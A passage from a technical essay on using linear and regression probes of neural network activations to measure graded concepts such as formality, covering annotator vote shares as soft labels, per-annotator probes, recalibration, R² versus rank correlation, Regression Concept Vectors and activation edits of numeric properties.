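Networks trained end to end on coarse labels can be worse at tracking degree. Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2023, *A generalized framework to predict continuous scores from medical ordinal labels*) trained networks to sort photographs of premature babies' retinas into three classes of disease severity, then compared their outputs with finer judgements by experts. An ordinary classifier separated the most severe class from the others with an AUROC of 0.98, but its rank correlation with the experts' ordering of 100 images was only 0.84. It gave most images that the experts rated 1 to 3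 on a scale from 1 to 9 scores near the bottom of its range, and it gave images rated 4 scores across the entire range.

When Hoebel and colleagues averaged 50 predictions per image, each with random parts of the network switched off, the rank correlation rose to 0.94 while the AUROC rose only to 0.99. So two models with almost the same AUROC can differ considerably in how well they track degree. A linear probe should be less prone to plateaus, because it cannot change the activations to push the classes apart. Its scores can still plateau if the network's activations do.

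Wang and colleagues made damaged copies of sentences from news and books by inserting or deleting one to five tokens or shuffling a stretch of five. They trained a linear probe to separate the originals from the damaged copies. On three English benchmarks, the probe then distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the language model's sentence probabilities did. These results leave open whether the probe also tracks how ungrammatical a sentence is.

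Linguists often treat acceptability as graded, and a sentence with one wrong verb ending is surely more acceptable than a random string of words. But the benchmarks contain only binary labels and matched pairs, so they cannot show whether the probe scores the first higher. The researchers know how many words they inserted or deleted to make the training data, so a simple test would be to check whether the score falls as that number rises.

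On a Dutch benchmark of matched pairs, a probe for Google's language model Gemma-2-9B gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in 84 per cent of pairs. When any grammatical sentence could be compared with any ungrammatical one, the AUROC was 0.73. The score evidently also varies with other features of a sentence, which cancel out within a pair. Unrelated texts aren't matched in this way, so such features could distort a comparison of their formality.

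### The whole range and the middle

Hazenoot and colleagues tested more directly whether a probe's scores track how much of a concept is present. They used sentences from company reports and news articles that experts had labelled for environmental, social and governance (ESG) content. The best probes classified 95, 92 and 86 per cent of the sentences correctly on the three topics. Because the labels are binary, Hazenoot and colleagues leave a comparison with graded human judgements to future work.

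As a substitute, the researchers built paragraphs of ten sentences, k of them about the topic, and correlated the scores with k. They compared probes with concept vectors extracted from a non-linear classifier. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations across four language models and three topics. A "mixed" paragraph contains at least one sentence about the topic and at least one that is not.

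| Score | All paragraphs | Mixed paragraphs only | Expected from the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations averaged over all tokens | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.90 |
| Probe with the summary of tokens that validated best | 0.61 to 0.89 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.85 |
| Average of five concept vectors | 0.41 to 0.83 | 0.15 to 0.79 | 0.34 to 0.77 |

The last column is an estimate from the earlier formula for extreme groups. Leaving out the paragraphs at either end reduces the variance of k by a third, so the correlation should fall even if a score tracks k equally well across its whole range. The probes' correlations fall by about the estimated amount. The lowest correlation for the concept vectors, 0.15, is well below the expected 0.34. For at least one model and topic, much of the overall correlation came from paragraphs that were entirely about the topic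 or not about it at all.

The same adjustment matters for human ratings. If a probe's scores correlate at 0.80 with normally distributed ratings across all the texts, the correlation within the middle half should be about 0.45. Finding 0.45 there is no reason to think that the probe fails on middling texts, but finding 0.10 would be.

The good result for averaged activations is less impressive than it looks. The score of an average is the average of the scores. If all concept sentences scored s₁ and all others s₀, and the sentences were equally long and did not affect each other, the paragraph would score

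(k·s₁ + (10 − k)·s₀) / 10

This rises linearly with k even though the probe cannot distinguish a strongly environmental sentence from a weakly environmental one. The test therefore shows that the probe can estimate how much of a paragraph is about a topic. An analyst of company reports may want that estimate, but a similar estimate for formality would not measure how formal a paragraph is, because ten slightly formal sentences do not make a very formal paragraph.

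In one of the paper's misclassified sentences, a company declares its commitment to a business that is "economically, socially and environmentally conscious". The sentence clearly mentions the environment, but only in one word. The experts gave it an environmental label of 0, but the concept vectors scored it among the high positives.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to a language model's character traits. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) describes a version in which the vector for a trait is the difference in means between prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it.

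*Neural Transparency* (2025) uses projections onto such vectors to show people what personality a chatbot's instructions are likely to produce. Its test material included five sets of instructions at each of five levels of a trait. The scales of the scores varied widely between traits, even after division by the length of each vector, so the researchers rescaled the scores using instructions written to express each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible. Without a step like this, a score of 3 for one trait and 2 for another does not mean that the first trait is stronger.

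With five levels, researchers can also check the middle of the range separately. This is useful because a probe's scores can correlate strongly with degree over the whole range even if they barely change in the middle.

Ma and colleagues convert projections into trait scores from 0 to 100. A language model scores responses to the encouraging and discouraging prompts, and these two scores are assigned to the ends of the vector. The score for a neutral prompt depends on where its activation falls between them. If the ends have scores of 10 and 90 and the neutral activation lies 40 per cent of the way along the vector from the low end, the trait score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

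The judge never scores the responses to the neutral prompt. The score of 42 depends on trait expression rising in a straight line between the two ends, but the paper assumes linearity only for small changes in the activation, and the ends may be far apart. If the trait stays weak until the activation is close to the encouraging end, the judge might give the neutral responses 15. Ma and colleagues report that their scores change less than questionnaire results when the wording changes, which makes the scores more repeatable but not necessarily accurate.

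### What recalibration can repair

The two judged ends are a minimal form of recalibration, which means using graded data to convert scores into degrees. A better form uses ratings of sample texts, including middling ones, from the kind of material the probe will measure. The researcher plots the ratings against the scores and fits a curve that never falls. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) includes such plots for ratings of how positive, how aroused and how dominant the emotion in a text is. Some of them show results for a vector from one collection of texts applied to another, which also tests whether the relationship carries over.

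If a probe's slope is too steep because its training set contained only clear cases, recalibration can correct the slope. It can also correct a constant that reflects the share of positives, and straighten a curved relationship. One network in Hoebel and colleagues' study compared each image with healthy examples. It ranked the retinas fairly well but matched the experts' scale poorly, and a fitted curve can reduce this kind of error. The curve has only a few parameters, so fitting it takes far fewer ratings than training a new probe with thousands of weights. The ratings must be graded, because recalibrating on binary labels produces log-odds again.

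Recalibration cannot correct a wrong direction, because a non-decreasing curve never reverses the order of two texts. In the earlier treaty-language example, the probe trained on binary labels ranked texts rated 5 just below texts rated 4, so the best non-decreasing curve assigns 4.5 to both groups. Likewise, if a danger probe scores a threat to a bystander the same as a harmless remark, every curve will give them the same degree.

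The errors that remain after recalibration help identify the problem. If they are large but unrelated to anything else about the texts, the ratings may be noisy or the activations may contain little information about degree. If the recalibrated scores are consistently too low for treaties and too high for business letters, the probe's direction is probably wrong, and the graded ratings would be better used to train a new probe.

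## Training probes on the spread of annotators' answers

Many datasets have several yes-or-no votes on each text rather than graded ratings. Researchers usually reduce the votes to the majority answer before training, so a text that three of five annotators call formal gets the same label as one that all five call formal.

The majority answer also depends on which annotators are asked. Suppose that 60 per cent of all possible annotators would call a message formal. If five are chosen at random, the majority will say yes only 68 per cent of the time, and two such panels will agree on the label only 57 per cent of the time. With 51 annotators, the majority will say yes about 93 per cent of the time, but the message will then get the same label, 1, as one that every annotator would call formal.

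### Putting the vote share into the loss

A researcher can train on the vote share v instead, by putting v in place of the label y in the cross-entropy loss. The loss is then lowest when the probe's output, p = σ(w·h + b), equals v. Its gradient with respect to w is

(σ(w·h + b) − v)h

and the optimiser moves w the opposite way. If the probe outputs 0.8 for a message with three yes votes out of five, the gradient is 0.2h, so the next step lowers the output towards 0.6. With the majority label of 1, the gradient is −0.2h, and the step raises the output.

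The same votes can also serve as ordinary labels of 0 and 1. One method repeats the message five times, with three copies labelled 1 and two labelled 0, and gives each copy a weight of one fifth. The gradients add up to [3(p − 1) + 2p]h/5 = (p − 0.6)h, as before. Another method draws a new label at the start of every epoch (a pass through the training set), choosing 1 with a probability of 0.6. At an output of 0.8, the gradient is −0.2h in 60 per cent of epochs and 0.8h in the rest, which averages 0.2h.

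For a linear probe, soft targets and equally weighted repeated votes produce the same loss function. This loss is convex in the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a penalty on large weights makes the minimum unique. Training on labels drawn afresh each epoch approaches the same minimum if the steps shrink enough during training to average out the noise.

Some logistic regression programs accept only labels of 0 and 1 but allow weights. A researcher can still train on vote shares with these programs by including each text twice, once labelled 1 with weight v, the share of votes for that label, and once labelled 0 with weight 1 − v. De Vries and Thierens (2024) test this method in *Learning with Confidence*. If the researcher instead counts every vote as a separate example with equal weight, a text with 20 votes has ten times the influence of a text with 2. This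 can be reasonable, since a share based on more votes is more reliable, but it changes the loss function and can change the probe.

Vote shares can also determine the scale of the scores, which perfectly separable binary labels do not. For a text at x = 1 with a vote share of 0.9 and one at x = −1 with a share of 0.1, the best weight is ln 9, or about 2.2, even without a penalty. A probe with more weights than training texts can still fit almost every vote share exactly, including its sampling error, so in practice it needs the penalty.

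### Results from whole networks

Most of the evidence for soft labels comes from training whole networks. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had people sort 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, deer and truck. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements, about 51 per photograph.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network on either the full spread of annotators' answers or a single label per photograph. Training on the full spread raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on other photographs from the same collection, and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on photographs of less familiar things, such as an ibex that counts as a deer. It also reduced the cross-entropy loss by 29 per cent on the first set and 38 per cent on the second, and made the networks far less confident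 in their wrong answers.

People disagreed about these photographs mainly because the images are only 32 pixels wide. Each photograph has a correct answer, so when half the annotators call one a cat, the split reflects uncertainty about what it shows rather than the degree to which the animal is a cat. Formality has no hidden correct answer of this kind, so the gains in accuracy are weak evidence that the same training would improve a formality probe.

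Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, used CIFAR-10H to test whether it matters if a deep network trains on soft targets or on labels drawn from the votes each epoch. A deep network's loss has many minima, so methods with the same average gradient can reach different ones. With all the votes available, drawn labels gave a loss of 0.505 on held-out vote distributions and soft targets gave 0.510, an insignificant difference. Majority labels gave 0.728. Drawn labels and soft targets still led to different solutions. The loss curved more than twice as steeply around the soft-target solution, and it rose considerably along the straight line between the two.

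Hard labels that varied between epochs did slightly better than soft targets in all 12 comparisons when each photograph had only 5 to 50 votes. None of the differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and each setting had only five runs. Keeping each sampled label for 50 epochs raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669, presumably because a large network can memorise a label that stays the same for long enough.

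### Results on frozen embeddings

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) come closer to probing in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, where they left pretrained embedding models unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, using either the distribution of annotators' votes or the majority label. They used three datasets. In ChaosNLI, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In POPQUORN, they rated how polite a text is, in five categories. The third dataset is a selection of photographs from CIFAR-10H, including many that annotators labelled differently.

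The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ v_c ln(v_c/p_c), where v_c is the share of votes for category c and p_c is the probability the classifier assigns to c. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match.

| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
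| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The paper reports an average reduction in divergence of 32 per cent, but these figures give reductions of 13, 16 and 32 per cent, which average about 20. Some reduction is unsurprising because soft-label training minimises this divergence. Accuracy did not fall, which is more informative. The classifiers' uncertainty also matched disagreement among people more closely, though on ChaosNLI the correlation between the two rose only from 0.13 to 0.28.

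The politeness result is the most relevant to formality, but its classifier had a hidden layer, and the text embeddings came from a model built to produce them. Published tests of linear probes trained to predict human vote shares from a language model's hidden activations are hard to find. The convexity argument shows how such a probe would train, but how much better it would perform than one trained on majority labels is an open question.

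Some evidence about linear classifiers comes from outside probing. De Vries and Thierens compared methods of training on soft and hard labels, using logistic regression among other classifiers, on 17 tabular datasets with simulated labels. Soft labels consistently did better than hard ones when they were accurate, and did better in most settings when they were noisy. On hospital records with doctors' confidence scores, classifiers trained on soft labels predicted the recorded diagnosis no better than those trained on hard labels, but they estimated confidence more accurately.

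Vote shares also work with the difference in means. Each text joins both groups, with weight v among the positives and 1 − v among the negatives:

s = Σ vh / Σ v − Σ (1 − v)h / Σ (1 − v)

De Vries and Thierens simulated this kind of weighted mean with two overlapping groups whose exact probabilities they knew. The weighted mean was closer to the true mean than an average over hard labels at every sample size, and its advantage was largest in small samples. When they added random errors to the probabilities but not to the hard labels, the hard labels gave more accurate estimates in large samples. One likely reason is that De Vries and Thierens clipped the noisy probabilities at 0 and 1. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, clipping turns a true probability of 0 into 0.04 on average, and collecting more examples does not remove this bias. Vote shares from randomly chosen annotators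 don't have this bias, because they equal the true yes-rate on average.

### Asking annotators how sure they are

A vote share does not record doubts that all the annotators have in common. If each of them is 51 per cent sure that a photograph shows a cat and 49 per cent sure that it shows a dog, they all vote for "cat" and the vote share is 1. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, therefore had about six people per photograph give the most likely category and its probability. Participants could also add a second category and its probability, and rule out any categories they considered impossible.

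Networks trained with these answers, from six people per photograph, had a loss of 1.37 on held-out CIFAR-10H labels, compared with 1.33 for networks trained with about 51 votes per photograph and 2.03 for those trained with single labels. Six people were roughly as useful as 51 but took longer in total, about 190 seconds per photograph compared with 90, because a set of answers took a median of 32 seconds and a vote about 1.8. The method is most useful when annotators are scarce, as doctors are. The form asked people to consider how 100 other crowd workers would respond, so the answers may combine personal doubt with a guess at how others would vote.

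Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, collected probabilities for concept labels, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Each of 89 people described 28 attributes of two birds. They tended to understate small probabilities and overstate large ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100 per cent. The original labels recorded confidence only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Changing the number assigned to "probably" sometimes had a large effect on models that received the labels as corrections, so asking annotators for a number is safer.

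Collins and colleagues could check the annotators' confidence against known facts about each species. Formality has no such standard, so a researcher can only compare one annotator's stated probability with other people's votes.

### How many votes per text

Near an even split, the share of annotators who answer yes has a standard error of 0.22 with five annotators, 0.16 with ten and 0.07 with 51. Five annotators who are each equally likely to say yes or no will be unanimous one time in 16.

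This noise matters less for training a linear probe than one might expect, because the gradient is linear in v and the errors average out over many texts. For a fixed number of votes, it can even be best to collect a single vote on each text. Suppose that a text's true yes-rate typically differs by 0.1 from the rate its activation predicts, and that single votes have a variance of 0.2 around the true rate. With m votes on each of n texts, the error variance of a least-squares direction is proportional to

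(0.01 + 0.2/m) / n

Compared with one vote on each of 5,000 texts, five votes on each of 1,000 texts then give 1.2 times the error variance, and fifty votes on each of 100 texts give 3.3 times. The calculation assumes that texts are easy to obtain and that a randomly chosen annotator casts each vote. If one annotator labels all the emails and another all the contracts, the probe will partly learn the difference between the annotators.

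Single votes cannot show which texts people disagree about, so the test set still needs several votes per text.

### Camps, and a probe for each annotator

Collecting more votes does not reveal why people disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement and includes an example from one of its datasets. Four annotators rated how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" ask the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean is 1.25, which would make the pair a weak paraphrase, but no annotator gave a rating near it.

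The vote share also depends on who is on the panel. If older annotators call a message formal 90 per cent of the time and younger ones 20 per cent, the expected share of "formal" votes is 55 per cent with equal numbers of each and 76 per cent if four in five annotators are older.

Much disagreement seems to come from the texts or the instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 language models disagreed with people and with each other mostly on texts that divided the human annotators. But language models learn from human writing and may have absorbed the same differences of opinion, so this result does not rule out camps of annotators with different views.

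A probe can represent the differences between annotators if the dataset records who cast each vote. The simplest design gives every annotator j the same direction and a personal threshold:

p_j = σ(w·h + b_j)

The threshold does the job of the severity term in Kennedy and colleagues' hate-speech model. If annotators also attend to different things, such as vocabulary or manner of address, each needs a personal change of direction u_j:

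p_j = σ((w + u_j)·h + b_j)

A penalty on u_j keeps each annotator's direction close to the shared one unless their votes give good reason for a different one. The penalty is necessary because most annotators cast few votes compared with the number of entries in u_j, which is 4,096 for a model such as Llama-3-8B. Annotators averaged 186 votes each in the competition's irony dataset and 37 in its sarcasm dataset. A personal threshold adds only one number per annotator.

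Averaging the outputs p_j gives a predicted vote share. The variance of a randomly chosen annotator's vote is the average of p_j(1 − p_j), which reflects uncertainty about each person's vote, plus the variance of the p_j, which reflects differences between people. The spread of the p_j separates these two sources of variance, which the vote share alone cannot do.

| Outputs for four annotators | Predicted vote share | Uncertainty about each vote | Differences between annotators |
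|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

A probe output of 0.5 for one annotator may mean that the annotator would vote differently on different occasions, or that the activation lacks the information needed to predict their vote. Repeat votes from the same annotator would help distinguish these cases.

The three teams in the competition with the best overall results at predicting distributions all predicted each annotator's answers first and then combined the predictions. Most teams fine-tuned or prompted whole language models, so the results support the general approach rather than any particular probe. Predicting individual answers worked much better in the datasets with four annotators than in the irony dataset with 506, where only the winning system was significantly better than always giving the most frequent label. The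 leading systems on the four-annotator datasets also used the annotators' written explanations, which a probe would not normally have.

Examples of a person's earlier labels seem to be important for predicting that person's other labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model ten examples from each annotator and came second overall. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) found that prompted models predicted individual labels poorly, often giving every annotator the same answer. The competition tested only annotators who appeared in the training data. For a new person, a per-annotator probe has no b_j or u_j and can give only an average or a range.

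### Scoring a probe against votes

Even a perfect probe will look poor when researchers score it against majority labels from small panels. On texts with a true yes-rate of 0.6, a probe that estimated that rate exactly would match the majority of five annotators only 68 per cent of the time. Comparing the probe's output with the vote share avoids this ceiling, but researchers then have to choose a distance measure.

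Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the probe outputs the true yes-rate, but this minimum is above zero whenever annotators disagree. For an evenly divided text it is 0.69. KL divergence subtracts the minimum, so a perfect match with the votes scores zero. Leonardelli and colleagues cite other counterintuitive properties of cross-entropy and replace it with the Manhattan distance for the irony data. For yes-or-no votes, this distance is 2|v − p|, where v is the share of annotators who voted yes and p is the probe's predicted probability of yes.

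The Manhattan distance is easier to interpret, but it can give a wrong output a better score than the correct one when a text has few votes. If a text has a true yes-rate of 0.6 and a single vote, an output of 0.6 is 0.96 away from the vote on average, while an output of 1 is 0.80 away. Squared error does not have this problem. One team trained its system on absolute error to match the competition's measure and tied for first place on the irony data.

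Sampling error also limits how low the scores can go. With five votes and a true yes-rate of 0.3, an output of exactly 0.3 has an average Manhattan distance of 0.35 from the observed votes. The irony items had about five votes each, and the best system scored 0.422, compared with 0.518 for always predicting the most frequent distribution. The best system may therefore have been closer to the best achievable score than 0.422 suggests.

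*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tests how well a model identifies disputed items by comparing the predicted variance p(1 − p) with the variance of the votes. Yes-rates of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance, so a formality probe with its labels reversed would get a perfect score. The paper therefore also measures the gap between predicted and actual yes-rates.

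## Regression probes for the intensity of a concept

When a dataset rates how formal each text is, a researcher can train a probe to predict the rating itself. The meaning of the predicted number depends on where the training numbers came from. A rating of formality or danger depends partly on how people use the scale, whereas a year of birth or the area of a cell nucleus has a correct value regardless of anyone's opinion.

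### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting the noise in the ratings. If the activations h and ratings y both have a mean of zero, it finds the w that minimises

Σ (y − w·h)² + λ|w|²

The solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where H has one row per text and I is the identity matrix.

If the entries of the activation are uncorrelated, the penalty multiplies each least-squares weight by s/(s + λ), where s is the entry's sum of squares over all the texts. With λ = 10, an entry with s = 90 keeps 90 per cent of its weight and one with s = 10 keeps half. The penalty therefore shortens w and turns it towards entries that vary a lot.

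Even without a penalty, the probe's outputs vary less than the ratings unless it predicts them perfectly. If outputs and ratings are jointly normal and the probe explains half the variance in the ratings, texts rated two standard deviations above the mean get outputs only one standard deviation above it on average. The outputs are still the best guesses for the texts that receive them, but the probe will understate the formality of very formal texts such as treaties.

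### R² and rank correlation

The usual measure of a regression probe is the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the probe's output and ȳ is the mean rating. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that always outputs the mean, and negative for anything worse. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the outputs with the order of the ratings. Three probes for five texts rated 1 to 5 show the difference:

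| Outputs for the texts rated 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe in the middle row has the highest R² but puts two pairs of texts in the wrong order. The other two probes already order the texts correctly, and a few ratings would be enough to recalibrate them. Both measures are worth reporting because a low R² with a high rank correlation usually means that the probe's scale is wrong rather than its direction.

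Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained ridge regression probes on Llama-2's activations to predict where places are and when people died. They first reduced the activations to a few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². They suggest that the model represents space and time in its own coordinates, and that the probe needs the extra parameters to convert these into degrees and years.

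### Holding out topics and sources

With full activations and a random split into training and test data, the probes for the largest Llama-2 model had an R² of 0.91 for the locations of places around the world and 0.84 for the year in which historical figures died. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that this could happen even if the model represented only which country each place is in. The probe could learn a latitude for France from some French towns and assign it to other French towns.

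They therefore held out one whole country, century or other block at a time from the training data. They measured an item's error as the share of other items whose predicted positions are closer to the item's true position than its own prediction is, so guessing gives 0.5. For world places, holding out a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. For historical figures, holding out a century hardly changed it. For places in New York City, holding out a borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to guessing.

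*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a single country or century, every representation ordered the items poorly.

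Genre could confound a formality probe in the way country can confound other probes. In Pavlick and Tetreault's dataset, differences between news, blogs, emails and forum answers account for about 21 per cent of the variance in the scores, so a probe that predicted only each genre's mean score would have an R² of about 0.21. To test whether a probe also tracks formality within genres, a researcher can subtract each genre's mean from both the ratings and the probe's outputs, then correlate the residuals. Training on three genres and testing on the fourth is a harder test because it also shows whether the scale carries over to a new genre.

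Results can depend on the source of the texts, even within one genre. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) compared emotion vectors built from one language model's stories with vectors built from another's. In both sets, the main axis of variation matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, but the direction of that axis in the activations depended on which model had written the stories.

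Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every R² against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The share of the available range that a probe recovers is

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For places around the world, a baseline that used short letter sequences in the names scored 0.61, and the Llama-2 probes scored well above it. For New York City, the baseline scored 0.33 and the published probes scored between 0.22 and 0.36, so these probe scores are not evidence that the model has a map of the city.

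### Regression Concept Vectors

Regression can also replace the classifier in TCAV, Kim and colleagues' method for testing whether a network's output responds to a concept. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) does this for a network that classifies small images of breast lymph node tissue as tumour or non-tumour with 92 per cent accuracy. Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, which all vary by degree.

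The method has four steps:

1. Take images in which the outlines of the nuclei are known, and compute a measure c for each, such as the average area of its nuclei. Graziani and colleagues used 300 images of breast tissue and six measures.
2. Find the vector v for which v·h best predicts c by least squares, where h is the activation at some layer. This is the Regression Concept Vector, and it points towards activations for larger nuclei.
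3. For each of N new images, compute TCAV's directional derivative along v. This is the sensitivity S = ∇f(h)·v, where f is the network's estimated probability of a tumour.
4. Combine the sensitivities into a score, using their mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Br = R² × μ/σ

Here R² measures how well v fits the concept. Graziani and colleagues then divide all the Br scores by the largest absolute value among them, so the scores lie between −1 and 1.

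The TCAV score is the share of sensitivities that are positive, whatever their size. Suppose four images have sensitivities of 3, 2, 4 and −1 for one concept, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −3 for another. The TCAV score is 0.75 for both. If R² is 0.6, Br before rescaling is 0.64 for the first concept and −0.30 for the second, because the second concept's strong negative sensitivity outweighs its three weak positive ones.

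Two of the clearest results were for measures of texture. Contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ in brightness, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so more contrast made the network more likely to report a tumour. Correlation, which is high when neighbouring pixels have closely related brightness, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so more correlation made the network more likely to classify the image as "non-tumour". The contrast result agrees with medical practice, in which unusually dark nuclei are a sign of abnormality.

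TCAV and Br gave different results for the Euler coefficient, which counts the separate pieces of a shape minus its holes. Its R² was unstable and close to zero on average, so its vectors may have been random directions. Over 30 repetitions, its TCAV scores differed from 0.5 with a p-value of 0.01, which just met the paper's threshold for significance, while its Br scores did not differ significantly from zero (p = 1.0). A random direction can produce sensitivities with mostly the same sign if the network's gradient is similar for all images. The R² factor in Br guards against this by shrinking the score of any concept that the activations do not predict. This works only if R² is computed on images that were not used to fit v, because a regression on a layer with thousands of entries can fit 300 arbitrary numbers perfectly.

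Br measures how consistent an effect is rather than how large, because multiplying every sensitivity by 100 leaves μ/σ unchanged. The scores are also rescaled, so a Br of −1 marks the strongest of the six concepts tested and could change if a seventh were added.

### Editing a birth year

A sensitivity describes the effect of a very small step. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, took larger steps to test whether a language model's answers would change accordingly. For each of six properties, including birth year, population and elevation, they asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known people or places. They recorded the model's activation h at the end of the name and its answer y, and used y rather than the true value as the target.

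They then used partial least squares, which looks for directions along which the activations and the answers vary together. Apart from any rescaling of the entries, the first direction is proportional to

Σ (y − ȳ)h

so each person counts in proportion to how far their birth year is from the average. If y were a binary label, this would be the difference in means. Later directions account for what the earlier ones leave over. Seven directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. The other properties reached at least 0.79, except for elevation at 0.43.

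Heinzerling and Inui edited Llama 2's answers by adding a multiple of one direction to the activations in five neighbouring layers. Without edits, the model correctly gives 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. As they pushed further along the first direction, the answer changed to 1929, 1932 and 1941. In the opposite direction, it changed to 1882, then 1619, then 1888. The fifth direction changed the answer more smoothly, over a range from 1880 to 2012. For the population of the German town of Zittau, a single step changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and further steps led to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth.

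Across 100 new people or places per property, the rank correlation between edit size and the model's answer was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest property to predict but one of the easiest to edit, so R² is a poor predictor of how well a direction will steer the model.

The edits also had side effects. Moving along the birth-year direction also changed the model's answer for year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68. This is partly expected, since people born later die later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, edits affected other properties almost as consistently as the intended one (0.53 against 0.65 on average). Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use shared directions for "larger" and "smaller" numbers in general. Moving along a direction for the intensity of danger might similarly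 raise the intensity of whatever else a text describes, so a steering test should include ratings of other concepts.

### Ratings are not measurements

No probe can predict the part of a mean rating that depends on which annotators gave it, so the highest R² a probe can reach equals the reliability of the ratings. In Pavlick and Tetreault's dataset, this maximum is 0.83 for emails but 0.39 for news, so a probe with an R² of 0.35 on news would be close to the maximum. For all four genres together, the ceiling is about 0.78. With the genre floor of 0.21, a probe with an R² of 0.60 would recover (0.60 − 0.21)/(0.78 − 0.21), or about 68 per cent, of the range between floor and ceiling.

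The reliability of ratings also differs between languages. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), human ratings of formality correlated with each other at 0.81 for English texts and 0.62 for Hebrew. Ratings by the language model GPT-4o-mini correlated with human ratings at 0.77 in English but only 0.37 in Russian, though with just 30 texts per language. A probe trained on GPT-4o-mini's Russian ratings could predict those ratings well and still be a poor measure of what Russian speakers consider formal.

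Annotators also use rating scales differently. For the same texts, one may give ratings from 2 to 4 and another from 1 to 5. Subtracting each annotator's mean and dividing by their standard deviation puts their ratings on a common scale, provided they rated comparable texts. If one annotator rated only contracts, subtracting that person's mean would remove any real difference in average formality between contracts and other texts.

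Finally, a rating scale has a maximum. On a five-point scale, a business contract and a royal charter may both get a 5, although the charter is more formal and its activation lies further along the formality direction. Least squares may then give the charter's distinctive phrases a negative weight, as it did with the treaty phrases under binary labels. Researchers can extend the scale or use a regression that treats a 5 as "at least 5". Least squares also treats the gaps between neighbouring ratings as equal, which they may not be.

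Despite these problems, ratings can improve directions built from contrasting examples. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, combined difference vectors between contrasting words with human ratings of formality, complexity, size and danger. The combined directions predicted the ratings much better than the difference vectors alone, especially where the difference vectors had predicted them poorly.

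Difficulty is a useful intermediate case because researchers can estimate it from how many people solve a problem, without asking for opinions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes predicted how difficult mathematics problems are for people, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. The correlations were only 0.40 to 0.64 when probes predicted how often a language model would solve the same problems. Researchers therefore need to specify whom a problem is difficult for, just as they need to specify whose standards of formality apply.

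### Essay scores

In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ridge regression probes to predict human scores for student essays, both for overall quality and for traits such as organisation and word choice. They gave a language model the assignment, the essay and an instruction to evaluate one trait, then trained a probe on the model's activations. Each probe was trained on essays from seven assignments and used to predict scores on an eighth.

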